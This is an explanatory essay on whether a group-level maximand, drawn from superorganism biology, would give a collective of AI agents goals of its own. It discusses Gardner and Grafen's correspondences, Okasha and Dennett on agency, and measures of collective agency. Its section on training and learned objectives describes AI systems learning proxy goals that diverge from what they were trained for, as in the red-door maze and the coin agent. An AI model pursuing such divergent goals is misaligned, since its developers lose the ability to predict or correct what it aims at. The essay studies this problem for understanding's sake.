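# Whether a group-level maximand would give an AI collective goals of its own

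## What a group-level maximand is, and what it leaves open

A group-level maximand is a single quantity that a whole group appears to make as large as possible. Biologists use the idea for insect colonies, whose members work together so closely that a colony can look like one animal. Under strict conditions, biologists can show that natural selection shapes such a group as though it were one agent with one aim. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can do something similar by training several programs together on one joint score, so that training keeps behaviour that raises the score and discards the rest. The mathematics of maximands does not settle whether a collective built in this way has a goal of its own.

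Honeybee workers eat the eggs that other workers lay, and the short explanation is that they want the queen's offspring to grow up instead. The philosopher Okasha (2022) gives this explanation in *Goal Attributions in Biology* but warns against taking it at face value. A bee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for such a want to move it, and it follows its hormones instead.

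A developer might select control programs for delivery robots over thousands of rounds, keeping those whose fleets delivered the most parcels. In the resulting fleet, one robot waits at a junction to let a fuller one pass, and another gives up its charging slot. An observer would say that the fleet wants parcels delivered. Some state inside the programs might stand for the fleet's total deliveries and steer the robots. That would be a represented goal, which is an inner state, conscious or not, that stands for an outcome and helps cause behaviour that brings it about. Or each robot might only follow a rule such as "yield to the heavier vehicle", with nothing anywhere that stands for the total. The fleet would then show a design-like pattern, which is behaviour that selection or training has shaped as though for a purpose, with no inner state that stands for the purpose.

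### The group as a maximizing agent

The formal version of the idea comes from the biologists Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*. They borrowed a device from economics and control theory called an optimization program, where "program" has nothing to do with software. It has three parts:

- a strategy *s*, which is what the agent does;
- a strategy set *S*, which holds everything the agent could do;
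- an objective function *F*(*s*), which gives each strategy in *S* a number for how well it serves the objective.

The maximand is the value of *F*. A strategy *s*\* is optimal if *F*(*s*\*) ≥ *F*(*a*) for every strategy *a* in *S*, and suboptimal otherwise.

Gardner and Grafen then fill in the parts from a model of a population that lives in *M* separate groups. Each group *i* counts as one agent. Its strategy is its phenotype π_i, meaning the group's whole form and behaviour, and the strategy set is Π, all the phenotypes that a group could have. For the objective function they take *W*, the group's fitness, which determines its expected reproductive success. The program for group *i* then reads:

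**choose π_i from Π so as to maximize *W*(π_i)**

This is the group-as-maximizing-agent analogy. The word "choose" is part of the analogy, since in the model the members' genes determine the group's phenotype. Gardner and Grafen call the choice of *W* largely arbitrary and say they followed earlier writers on superorganisms, the usual name for groups with their own adaptations.

Anyone can write down such a program for any group at all. To justify it, one has to show that selection really does push groups towards higher *W*. Gardner and Grafen do this with the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes the frequency of genes. Let *p* measure how much of some gene an individual or a group carries, and let *w* be expected reproductive success relative to the population average. For individual *j* in group *i*:

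**expected change in *p* = cov(*w*_i, *p*_i) + average over groups of cov(*w*_ij, *p*_ij)**

The first term is selection between groups, which is positive when groups rich in the gene leave more offspring than other groups. The second is selection within groups, which is positive when carriers leave more offspring than their groupmates. Selection within groups can favor a gene that harms the group. If the second term is zero, selection between groups produces all the change, so group fitness reliably predicts what selection will do.

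Gardner and Grafen make "reliable guide" precise with six correspondences between the optimization program and the action of selection. If every group is optimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency (I) and no rare new variant can spread (II). If all groups fall equally short of the optimum, no gene is expected to change in frequency (III), but at least one rare new variant could spread (IV). If groups differ in how well they do, each gene's expected change in frequency equals its covariance with the group's relative score on the maximand (V). Correspondence VI runs the other way, from selection to optimality. If no gene is expected to change in frequency and no new variant could spread, every group is behaving optimally.

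How many of these correspondences hold depends on whether selection acts within the group. In a clonal group, all members carry the same genes, so no gene can spread at another's expense. The second term is therefore zero, and all six correspondences hold. On this point, Gardner and Grafen found no mathematical difference between a clonal group and a single organism.

Four of the correspondences hold where something represses competition within groups, so that groupmates have the same expected reproductive success even if they differ genetically. The second term is again zero. But a better group phenotype may require a particular mix of genotypes, and nothing guarantees that rare variants will end up in the same group in the right mix. Correspondence IV therefore fails, which makes VI fail too, and a population can stay below its optimum. Egg-eating in honeybees is a standard example of such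 repression. Gardner and Grafen point out that this kind of policing cannot be an adaptation of the colony, because it has to be in place before selection can optimize colonies. They explain it by the interests of individual workers.

In the general case, where groupmates differ in both genes and success, Gardner and Grafen prove none of the six.

Real insect colonies did not quite fit this model, which treats group members as interchangeable. Twyman and Gardner's *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (2026) extended it to colonies with one queen and sterile workers. Only the queen reproduces, so there is no selection within the colony. The queen's genes determine the colony's phenotype in one version of the model, the workers' genes in another, and both together in a third. All six correspondences hold in each version. But if workers' genes affect the phenotype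 and workers share no genes with the queen, a gene that makes workers better at their jobs cannot be passed to the next generation, and correspondence V holds only in the trivial sense that it correctly predicts no change. Any relatedness above zero removes this problem.

| Correspondence | Clonal groups | Repressed competition | General case | One queen, sterile workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. All optimal: no gene changes in frequency | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
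| II. All optimal: no rare variant can spread | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| III. All equally suboptimal: no gene changes in frequency | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| IV. All equally suboptimal: some rare variant can spread | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| V. Groups differ: each gene changes by its covariance with the relative maximand | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but trivially if workers control the trait and are unrelated to the queen |
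| VI. No change, and no variant can spread: all are optimal | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The conditions are strict. Twyman and Gardner note that full monopoly by one queen is rare, known only from some stingless bees and some ants. A second queen, or workers that lay eggs, would restore selection within the colony, and all six correspondences would fail.

The table also depends on definitions. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, show that "no gene changes in frequency" can refer to the genes present or to every conceivable gene. Suppose groups of four come in three kinds, AAAA, BBBB and AABB, with equal success for all members of a group, and the mixed groups do best. Gene frequencies can then stay constant while the groups differ in fitness. If only the genes present count, this breaks correspondence V for groups with repressed competition.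 If every conceivable gene counts, the correspondence holds for those groups but fails for clonal groups unless clonal groupmates also have equal fitness. Okasha and Paternotte, and later Twyman and Gardner, also doubt that correspondence IV must fail under repression, since an improved group could be allowed to enter the population fully formed. Which cases are safe is therefore open to argument, although every version requires that there be no selection within groups.

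### What the correspondences do not show

Gardner and Grafen note that an optimization program states a problem "without the implication that this problem is actually solved", which is easy to forget when a group is called an agent. The program gives a group's phenotype a purpose even if the phenotype serves that purpose badly. Gardner and Grafen separate adaptation from optimality for the same reason. A trait is a group adaptation if selection has been improving it for the group's benefit, even if it is still far from the best available, but not if it merely happens to help the group, without such selection.

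Gardner and Grafen's model is also limited to hard-wired phenotypes. It leaves out flexible behaviour for simplicity, though they say that one could add it. All six correspondences can therefore hold for a group that cannot respond to anything, and such a group has no use for an inner state that represents *W*.

The members need not even interact. Okasha and Paternotte discuss groups of clonal aphids with no social life, which are adaptive groups by Gardner and Grafen's definition. The biologist G.C. Williams would not have called them that, because he distinguished a fleet herd of deer from a mere herd of fleet deer. Whether or not "adaptation" is the right word, the aphids show that a group can satisfy the mathematics of the maximand without any coordination, so evidence that a group represents a goal has to come from somewhere else.

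### Three meanings of "goal"

Part of the difficulty lies in the word "goal", which Okasha finds biologists using in three ways.

One use of "goal" refers to the endpoint of a regulated process. The human body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent and corrects for disturbances, and a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched. Philosophers have tried to define such goals by behaviour alone, noting that the process reaches its endpoint by different routes and despite interference. Okasha thinks these attempts have failed. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also reliably ends up in one place, and a salmon may head for a stream that has since dried up. If these processes have anything real in common, he suggests, the best candidate is an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps produce the behaviour.

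Researchers who study animal behaviour usually mean something more demanding, namely action caused by a mental representation of what the animal is trying to achieve. Piping plovers feign a broken wing when a predator comes near their young, and they adjust the display closely to the intruder's position and movement. Carolyn Ristau argued that the bird does this because it wants to lead the intruder away, which is a claim about what is happening inside the plover.

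Evolutionary biologists also speak of goals when they mean functions. They may say that a female rat kills her malformed offspring because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. They mean to explain why selection favoured the behaviour. Okasha defends this way of speaking as long as the animal's traits all serve one overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose.

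In the group-as-maximizing-agent analogy, "goal" has this evolutionary sense. It takes a further argument to show that a group has a goal in the plover's sense, and even a group that does regulate something may be regulating something other than its maximand. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that rise and sink each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that their movement responds to light intensity, but selection probably favoured something that went along with light, such as avoiding predators.

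### Two kinds of explanation

Biologists have standard terms for keeping these matters apart. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) recounts how Ernst Mayr divided biology into proximate questions, about how mechanisms work, and ultimate questions, about why organisms are the way they are. Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, later split each kind in two. Proximate questions cover a trait's mechanism and its development within a lifetime, while ultimate questions cover its evolutionary history and its adaptive significance.

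Mayr's example was a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch for the south on the night of August 25th. According to *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, his ultimate explanation was that the bird's ancestors behaved this way and reproduced successfully. This explanation does not require the bird to have any goal, not even the goal of reproducing.

Biologists use the word "ultimate" in conflicting ways, which *More on how and why* collects. Some mean a trait's function, others mean its history, and Gardner prefers to speak of an "adaptive rationale". But according to *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, even rival camps in the dispute over Mayr's terms agree that one should not confuse ultimate with proximate explanations.

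A group-level maximand is part of the ultimate explanation for why a group has the traits it does. A represented goal is a proximate cause, part of the mechanism that produces the group's behaviour. A colony with a maximand could represent it, represent a stand-in for it, or represent nothing at all, and the ultimate explanation would be the same in each case.

### Training objective and learned objective

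In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) draw a closely related distinction between what a system is *optimized* to do and what, if anything, it *optimizes* for. Their simplest example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but pursues no goal. The person who designed it did the optimizing, by searching through possible designs for one that would hold water.

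A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, may run a search of its own or, like the bottle cap, run none. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer, and they call the standard it uses to select among networks the base objective. If the resulting network is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and whatever it searches for is its mesa-objective. This report uses plainer terms. The training objective is the score by which training keeps some behaviours and discards others, and the learned objective is the goal, if any, that the trained system itself represents and pursues. "Learned objective" is a little broader than "mesa-objective", because Hubinger and colleagues tie their definition to explicit internal search, though they admit it is unclear whether a system needs search to have a coherent objective.

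The two objectives can differ because different goals can earn the same score in training. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The training objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would score the same throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two agents would behave differently. "Reach something red" is a proxy goal, one that went along with the training objective without being identical to it, as light goes along with safety for the plankton.

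*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every condition that occurs in training. More training under those conditions therefore cannot distinguish the objectives by performance. The problem has appeared in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

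Evolution is the usual comparison. As a first approximation, Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a base optimizer whose objective is genetic fitness. It produced plants, which have good heuristics but no aims, and humans, who do have aims. But few people care how common their genes are in the population, and some decide not to have children. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the same comparison and adds that the base objective and the learned one only have to agree on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. It still shows that a selection process can produce something with goals, and that those goals need not match what the process selected for.

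All of this concerns one network or one organism. For a collective, we also have to ask where a learned objective would be located. If the developer of the delivery fleet rewarded the total number of parcels delivered, each robot might separately represent that total. That would be a shared goal, held by each member, whereas a collective goal would belong to the fleet as a whole. The fleet might also have neither, if simple rules in each robot together produce good deliveries.

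If selection or training has given a collective of AI agents a group-level maximand, does the collective have a goal of its own, and is the maximand that goal? One answer is that the maximand describes only the collective's design, so talk of the collective's goal only explains why it has its traits. Another is that the collective has whatever goals best predict its behaviour, whether or not anything inside it represents them. The most demanding answer is that the collective has a goal only if some state of the group as a whole represents the outcome and helps to bring it about.

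## The view that the maximand describes design and nothing more

The most cautious answer is that the maximand describes only a group's design, which fits how biologists who work on maximands already write. Gardner's *The purpose of adaptation* (2017) describes organisms that "appear as if" selection had designed them to maximize their fitness, and Twyman and Gardner start from the same "as if" description.

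### The argument

The case for this answer has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The theorems link a group's phenotype, by way of its fitness, to changes in gene frequency.
2. The theorems take the step from genes to phenotype as given and set no condition on the mechanism behind it.
3. Two groups can be equally fit even if one contains a state that stands for the group's fitness and the other contains nothing of the kind.
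4. The theorems apply to both groups in the same way.
5. Therefore, the fact that a group has a maximand does not imply that it represents that maximand, or that it represents anything at all.

Anyone can check the first two premises against Gardner and Grafen's model. In it, a group's genotype γ_i is a list of its members' genotypes. A function *P* turns the list into the group's phenotype, and the fitness function *W* turns the phenotype into a number:

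**γ_i → π_i = *P*(γ_i) → *W*(π_i)**

Gardner and Grafen assume that each group genotype fully specifies a phenotype, and do not ask how. Hormones, reflexes or a shared plan might produce *P*. Selection favours two groups equally if they have the same *W*.

A group's phenotype can fairly be read as its whole form, including its inner states, so that groups with different inner states have different phenotypes. This reading does not help us infer a represented goal, because *W* still only gives each phenotype a number. For clonal groups, the correspondences also hold whatever the set of possible phenotypes contains, even if no phenotype in the set includes a representation of anything.

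Gardner's 2017 paper reaches the group maximand by another route, and the same gap appears there. He starts from a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher, according to which the increase in average fitness due to selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. To get a version for groups, Gardner takes the Price equation and lets the trait under study be group fitness itself. The fitness *w*_j of group *j* splits into a heritable part and an environmental part:

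***w*_j = *g*_j + *e*_j**

The environmental part does not vary systematically with the heritable part, so the covariance of *w*_j with *g*_j is simply the variance of *g*_j. If there is no selection within groups, this is the whole effect of selection:

**change in average group fitness due to selection = var(*g*_j)**

A variance is never negative, so selection can raise average group fitness but never lower it. Gardner's example is the Portuguese man-of-war, a jellyfish-like colony of clonal animals called zooids. The proof depends only on how much heritable fitness varies between colonies, not on how the zooids coordinate.

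Fitness need not rise, either. In Gardner's example, selfish individuals leave more offspring, so selection favours them. Average fitness then falls because everyone has more selfish neighbours. The theorem isolates the direction in which selection pushes fitness, and other changes can outweigh that push.

Gardner and Grafen remark that a clonal group and a single organism do not differ mathematically, but this does not imply that the group has a mind. Grafen had already established the same six correspondences for individual organisms, with inclusive fitness as the maximand. Inclusive fitness counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own, weighted by how closely they are related. His result does not depend on the organisms having brains, so it covers bacteria as well as chimpanzees. If having a maximand implied representing it, a bacterium would have to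 represent its own inclusive fitness, which is hard to believe of a single cell. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, makes the general point that treating evolved individuals as maximizing agents does not presuppose elaborate cognitive abilities.

The argument carries over to training. Two fleets that deliver the same number of parcels get the same score, whatever their programs contain.

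### When biologists may speak of agents

Okasha and Gardner have argued over why biologists speak of agents at all if the agent in the theorems need not have a mind.

Okasha argues that it is warranted to treat an evolved thing as an agent when it has unity of purpose. He takes this condition from the human case. A person's goals should fit together, or at least not clash badly, and the person's actions should tend to serve them. If too much of this is missing, we can't tell what the person is trying to do. In biology, only a whole organism can have a goal, though a single trait can have a function. Biologists can infer the organism's goal from the functions of its traits only if those functions serve the same end.

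An organism's traits do not always serve the same end. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant X chromosome whose "sperm killer" genes disrupt sperm production. These males make no sperm with a Y chromosome, and far fewer viable sperm than normal males. Their mating behaviour serves their own reproduction, but their sperm production benefits the X chromosome at their expense.

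Okasha's other real case is an ant infected with the parasitic liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass, clamps its jaws to the tip and stays there. This makes a sheep more likely to swallow it, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging still serves the ant. Okasha compares the infected ant to an agent with two incompatible goals, and he warns that a biologist who treats it as fully unified will not understand what it does.

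Members' selfish interests can divide a group in the same way. In a review that shares the title of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson writes that Okasha accepts groups as agents only when they resemble superorganisms. The delivery fleet might fail this condition if its developer had rewarded some robots for their own tallies, since those robots could learn to hold on to charging slots that the rest of the fleet needed.

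Unity of purpose concerns what traits are for. A geneticist can understand a fly by working out whose reproduction each trait serves, without having to ask what the fly intends. Wilson notes that even where Okasha thinks talk of agents is objectively justified, the traits that justify it are typically not psychological. One example is a cactus, described as having survival as its goal and its spines as a strategy.

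Wilson also objects that unity comes in degrees, in people as well as in plants. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes make the plant male-sterile. Okasha treats the sterility as a goal of those genes, not of the plant. Wilson replies that one could still treat the plant as the agent and say that it tolerates what its mitochondria do. If biologists are this free to choose between the two descriptions, neither can describe a state inside the plant.

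Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, thinks Okasha asks the wrong question. Okasha had remarked that scientists do not generally gain by treating things as if they had attributes they lack. Gardner answers that scientists do this all the time. Their models contain point masses and perfectly straight lines, and biologists who study population cycles in rabbits find it convenient to treat the number of rabbits as a complex number, with an imaginary part. Gardner considers such fictions justified if they help people understand the world.

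For Gardner, the concept of an agent helps biologists predict traits. To work out the best form of a trait, a biologist has to say what it would be best for, which requires an agent with a goal. The theorems about selection determine which agent and which goal to use. People are also good at reasoning about agents, and Gardner claims that logical problems which stump most people become easy when restated in terms of agents. The predictions are about which traits selection will favour, not what a particular colony will do on a given afternoon.

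Gardner and Okasha disagree about clonal groups. As Gardner describes Okasha's position, a trait of such a group counts as a group adaptation only if it has some explicitly social aspect. Gardner replies that the best trait for a clonal group is also the best for each member, so describing it as a group adaptation or an individual one leads to the same predictions, and both descriptions are valid. He treats a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium in the same way. A biologist may take the cell as the agent, or take the whole body as the agent and the cell's behaviour as part of its response to infection. But whether the cell represents a goal, in the sense of containing a state that stands for some outcome, is a matter of fact and not a choice of description. Gardner's method does not depend on the answer.

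Okasha answered his critics in *Reply to Dennett, Gardner and Rubin* (2019). In his 2022 paper he argues that talk of agents is more than idle metaphor because it captures "a real pattern in nature", unity of purpose, that talk of functions alone would miss. This claim is stronger than Gardner needs, since it is about organisms themselves and not only about how biologists reason. Neither Okasha nor Gardner says that a group has an inner state representing the end its traits serve.

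### Reasons that no member has

The premise most in need of evidence is that a group can do equally well without representing its goal. Such a group has what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called a free-floating rationale, a reason why a design works well that exists even if nobody has ever represented it. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which looks strikingly similar. Gaudí worked out his design in advance, with drawings and models, and could give reasons for it. The termites have no architect or foreman. Each one responds to what it meets nearby, and none has a plan of the mound or represents the good reasons for its shape.

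John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, made a related point about individuals in the early 1990s. They argued that organisms execute adaptations and do not pursue fitness as such. A taste for sugar, for example, led people's ancestors to ripe fruit, but in a supermarket the same taste leads to tooth decay. A creature that aimed at fitness would drop the habit when it no longer improved its fitness. Similarly, a robot whose only rule is "yield to the heavier vehicle" will keep yielding to vehicles that are heavy because they carry scrap.

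Behaviour can look planned and still come from such a rule. *Portia* spiders take detours around obstacles while they hunt, even when this means losing sight of the prey. Before setting off, the spider appears to scan the terrain, as if choosing a route. But according to Louise Barrett's account of the experiments, which Okasha reports, the spider does no planning. At each moment it picks its direction by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and this is enough to take it to the prey by the most direct route.

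The *Portia* case is weaker evidence than it may seem. On Barrett's account, the rule explains the spider's route. But the spider also has to keep going after the prey disappears from view, which may require some inner trace of the prey. The case does show that an observer's impression of planning is unreliable. Okasha adds that, according to many psychological studies, people tend from a young age to see intention and purpose where there is none. So someone who watches the delivery fleet and becomes convinced that it wants something has learned little about its programs.

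### How far the argument reaches

The argument shows that a maximand does not entail a represented goal. It does not support the further claim that groups with maximands have no represented goals. The theorems set no condition on the mechanism behind a phenotype, so they hold whether or not that mechanism represents a goal.

The theorems about individual organisms apply to people as much as to bacteria, and people have goals, though fitness is rarely one of them. Tooby and Cosmides can accept this, because wanting things is one of the adaptations that people execute. Their argument counts against fitness as the represented goal but allows for proxy goals. Someone who wants a warm meal, for example, represents the meal. A fleet might likewise represent something that correlated with deliveries in training, such as empty shelves at the depot.

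Some other animals probably have represented goals too. Scrub jays hide food for later, and they delay hiding it if other birds are watching. Nicola Clayton and her colleagues, who study the jays, insist that only beliefs, desires and memories can explain this. Okasha does not try to settle such cases, but he thinks some animals likely act on represented goals. He argues that if inner representations cause much of human behaviour, evolutionary continuity and similar nervous systems give us every reason to accept that the same is true of some animals.

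The ethologist David McFarland rejected all represented goals. He held that even people's belief in their own goals is a delusion that natural selection has programmed into them. Okasha suggests that McFarland thought so because he did not believe in mental representation at all. On that view, an AI collective would have no represented goal, but neither would its developers, and this conclusion would not depend on the theorems about maximands.

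The appeal to simplicity is a more tempting argument for the same conclusion, but a group's design is only an ultimate explanation of its behaviour. That explanation can make a represented goal look unnecessary. Some proximate mechanism still has to produce the behaviour, and anyone who leaves out a represented goal has to propose another mechanism.

*Biological agency* does not offer the missing support. It criticizes the idea that all organisms, even those without a nervous system, have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity. Proponents have claimed that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain this capacity, a claim the paper rejects as theoretically unsound. The criticism does not apply to a represented goal, because such a goal is part of a mechanism and selection can favour it like any other part.

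The claim that a particular group represents nothing therefore needs evidence about that group. Okasha's conclusion about the honeybee is based on facts about bees, and Barrett's conclusion about *Portia* on experiments. For the delivery fleet, someone would have to examine the programs. Some tasks or kinds of training may make represented goals likely, but we can't tell which ones from a maximand alone.

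Examining the members one at a time may not be enough, either. No termite represents the mound, but this alone does not show that the colony represents nothing. Dennett himself compares the brain to a termite colony. None of the billions of neurons in Gaudí's brain had any idea of a church, but together they enabled him to plan one.

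## The view that a collective has whatever goals best predict its behaviour

For Dennett, to have a goal is to behave in ways that can be reliably predicted by assuming that goal. He calls predicting things this way the intentional stance. He would therefore judge whether a termite colony has a goal by how well the assumption predicts its behaviour, rather than by looking inside it. A person playing against a chess program could in principle work out its next move from the physics of the chip or the design of the software, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and ask which move would help. If that assumption keeps giving good predictions, Dennett thinks there is no further question about whether the program really wants to win.

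Dennett answered the objection that this view puts the goal in the mind of the person predicting. In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the facts than a list of every detail, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Okasha also used the phrase "real patterns" for the way an organism's traits serve one end. The relevant patterns here are in behaviour, including what a thing would do in situations that have not come up.

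Some patterns are more reliable than others, so having a goal is a matter of degree. People can predict a thermostat by assuming that it wants a warm room, but only in a few situations. The same assumption about a person predicts more, such as that they will find a blanket or call a plumber. Dennett draws no sharp line between the two cases, so on his view a design-like pattern and a real goal are not different kinds of thing. If people can predict the delivery fleet in many situations by assuming that it wants parcels delivered, then it does want them delivered.

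### Measuring how much a goal helps

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. The mouse observes which one it is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. To find out how well the goal of getting cheese predicts this, they consider a family of model mice. Each model mouse gets the cheese with a certain frequency and is otherwise as random as possible, so the family covers every level of competence. They then take the model that best predicts the real mouse and compare it with random guessing:

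**goal-directedness = average log-probability of the behaviour under the best model − average log-probability under random guessing**

This mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. Anything scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect.

An obvious objection is that any behaviour fits some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. If a mouse wanders about, an observer can always say that it wanted to make exactly those movements. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up, rather than over its movements. They admit that their score for how goal-directed a system is depends heavily on this choice. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation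 gets the maximum score for a goal defined by its own actions, so they see little use in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They also mention penalizing complicated utility functions as another remedy. This fits Dennett's idea of a real pattern, since a goal that takes as long to state as the behaviour does not shorten the description.

The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour may differ from its training objective. MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent that had to reach a goal area on a small grid without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to several, the best policies scored lower on a measure of how strongly their behaviour indicated that the agent was pursuing the actual reward. This was because more ways of behaving now did well, which made success weaker evidence of that aim. The same policies still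 scored high for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest goal squares, because they always headed there. Similarly, the goal that best predicts the behaviour of a fleet trained on total deliveries might be to clear the nearest depot.

### When many agents count as one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give the most exact version of this view for groups in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent if its behaviour can be successfully predicted by treating its joint actions as rational and aimed at a goal. The members need not have the same aims, so a market of buyers and sellers might qualify.

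They describe a group by a causal game, a diagram of decisions, chance events and utilities with arrows showing what influences what. In the delivery fleet, each robot's route is a decision and a blocked street is a chance event. Each variable has a mechanism that fixes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of a street is how likely it is to be blocked. The mechanism of a decision is the robot's policy, the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. A robot that turns round at a blocked street has not changed its policy if turning round was already part of the rule. It would change its policy if it began to avoid that part of town once blockages became more common.

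A policy responds rationally to a utility if it is a rational choice for that utility in every context, meaning every full setting of the other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use the "best response" standard of rationality, which requires a policy to give the highest expected utility available while everything else stays fixed.

This view also faces the objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. If a utility function gives every outcome the same number, then every policy is a best response to it, and even a brick counts as a rational agent that is indifferent between outcomes. This description makes no false predictions because it is compatible with any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if it behaves differently in at least two contexts given the same observations, which a brick does not.

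The test is still weak. A robot would pass it even if its routing rule changed with the price of copper for no reason connected with deliveries, because under a constant utility function every change is equally good. A convincing case for a goal also needs a utility function that predicts which way the behaviour will change.

The last step is to define when a one-agent model is a valid abstraction of a many-agent model, meaning a simpler description that still gives the right answers. The definition uses two translations. One turns outcomes for the members into outcomes for the whole, such as each robot's deliveries into a fleet total. The other turns changes in the detailed model into changes in the simple one. If the city closes a street, for example, a researcher can add the closure to the detailed model, let all the robots settle on their policies, and translate the result into a fleet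 total. Or the researcher can translate the closure first and let a single imaginary agent choose. The abstraction is valid if both routes give the same probabilities for the outcomes, for every change that the researcher can translate. The simple model must therefore correctly predict what would happen under those changes, as well as what does happen.

### A goal that neither part has

An actor-critic system, a common design for AI systems that learn from reward, shows how this works. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) modelled a version that makes a single choice, in which neither part tries to maximize reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action it takes, not the reward itself. The critic's utility is highest when its prediction matches the actual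 reward, whether that reward is large or small.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and two states of the world, X and Y. Action A leads to state Y with probability 0.3, and action B with probability 0.8. State X gives a reward with probability 0.2, and state Y with probability 0.9. An accurate critic then predicts:

- for A, 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41;
- for B, 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76.

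The actor picks B. If the probability of reward in state Y falls to 0.1, the predictions change to 0.17 for A and 0.12 for B, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that cared only about reward would have made the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of the probabilities, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction, and its agent maximizes reward. In this sense, the reward is a collective goal that belongs to the whole system and to neither part.

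An analyst who studied only the parts could miss a collective's goal. Kenton and colleagues discuss a diagram that treats the critic as the only agent. Under the standard method for reading incentives off such diagrams, the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, although in practice it is trying to influence both. Kenton and colleagues suggested a coarser model that treats the whole system as one agent, and the later proof shows why that model is correct.

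The proof assumes that the critic rates both actions correctly. The critic's own utility does not guarantee this, because that utility depends only on the action the actor takes. If B were the better action but the critic badly underrated it, the actor would keep choosing A, and the critic would lose no utility from the error.

Agents that share a goal can get stuck in the same way. In an example adapted from Jørgensen and colleagues, two robots have to meet to hand over parcels. They deliver one parcel if both go to the north depot, two if both go to the south depot, and none if they go to different depots. Both robots want as many deliveries as possible, but if both are going north, neither can do better by switching alone, so the pair can settle at either depot. A single agent in charge of both robots would always choose south. The one-agent model therefore makes a false prediction, and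 the pair is not a collective agent under the best-response standard. If each robot instead chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice, both would go south and the abstraction would be valid.

Developers often train groups with a team reward, a single score given to all members for their joint result. The depot example shows that even if this training gives every member the same goal, the group may not behave like one agent with that goal. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents treats a human and a robot with the same utility as one agent, which they regard as an error in the procedure.

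### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested in a simulation how well a one-agent model can stand in for many people. It had five countries and 1,000 citizens, and each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

***aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²**

where *q* is pollution by the citizen's own country and *Q* is the world total. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differed from citizen to citizen. Jørgensen and colleagues then lowered *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new pollution levels from the votes of all the citizens. The task was to predict these levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 simulated changes how shifts in the citizens' preferences translate into shifts in their country's utility, and Jørgensen and colleagues tested it on 500 others.

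They compared three ways of voting. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn at random decides. The baseline always predicted the levels from before any change in preferences. For the random dictator, it used an average over draws.

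| Voting method | Error of the baseline | Error with countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The first result mainly confirms that the method works. When a country maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities, that sum has the same form as each citizen's utility, so Jørgensen and colleagues knew in advance that a valid one-agent model existed. The median result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. Under a random dictator, each draw gives the country the coherent goal of whoever was drawn, but the next draw brings a different goal, so no single goal predicts what the country will do.

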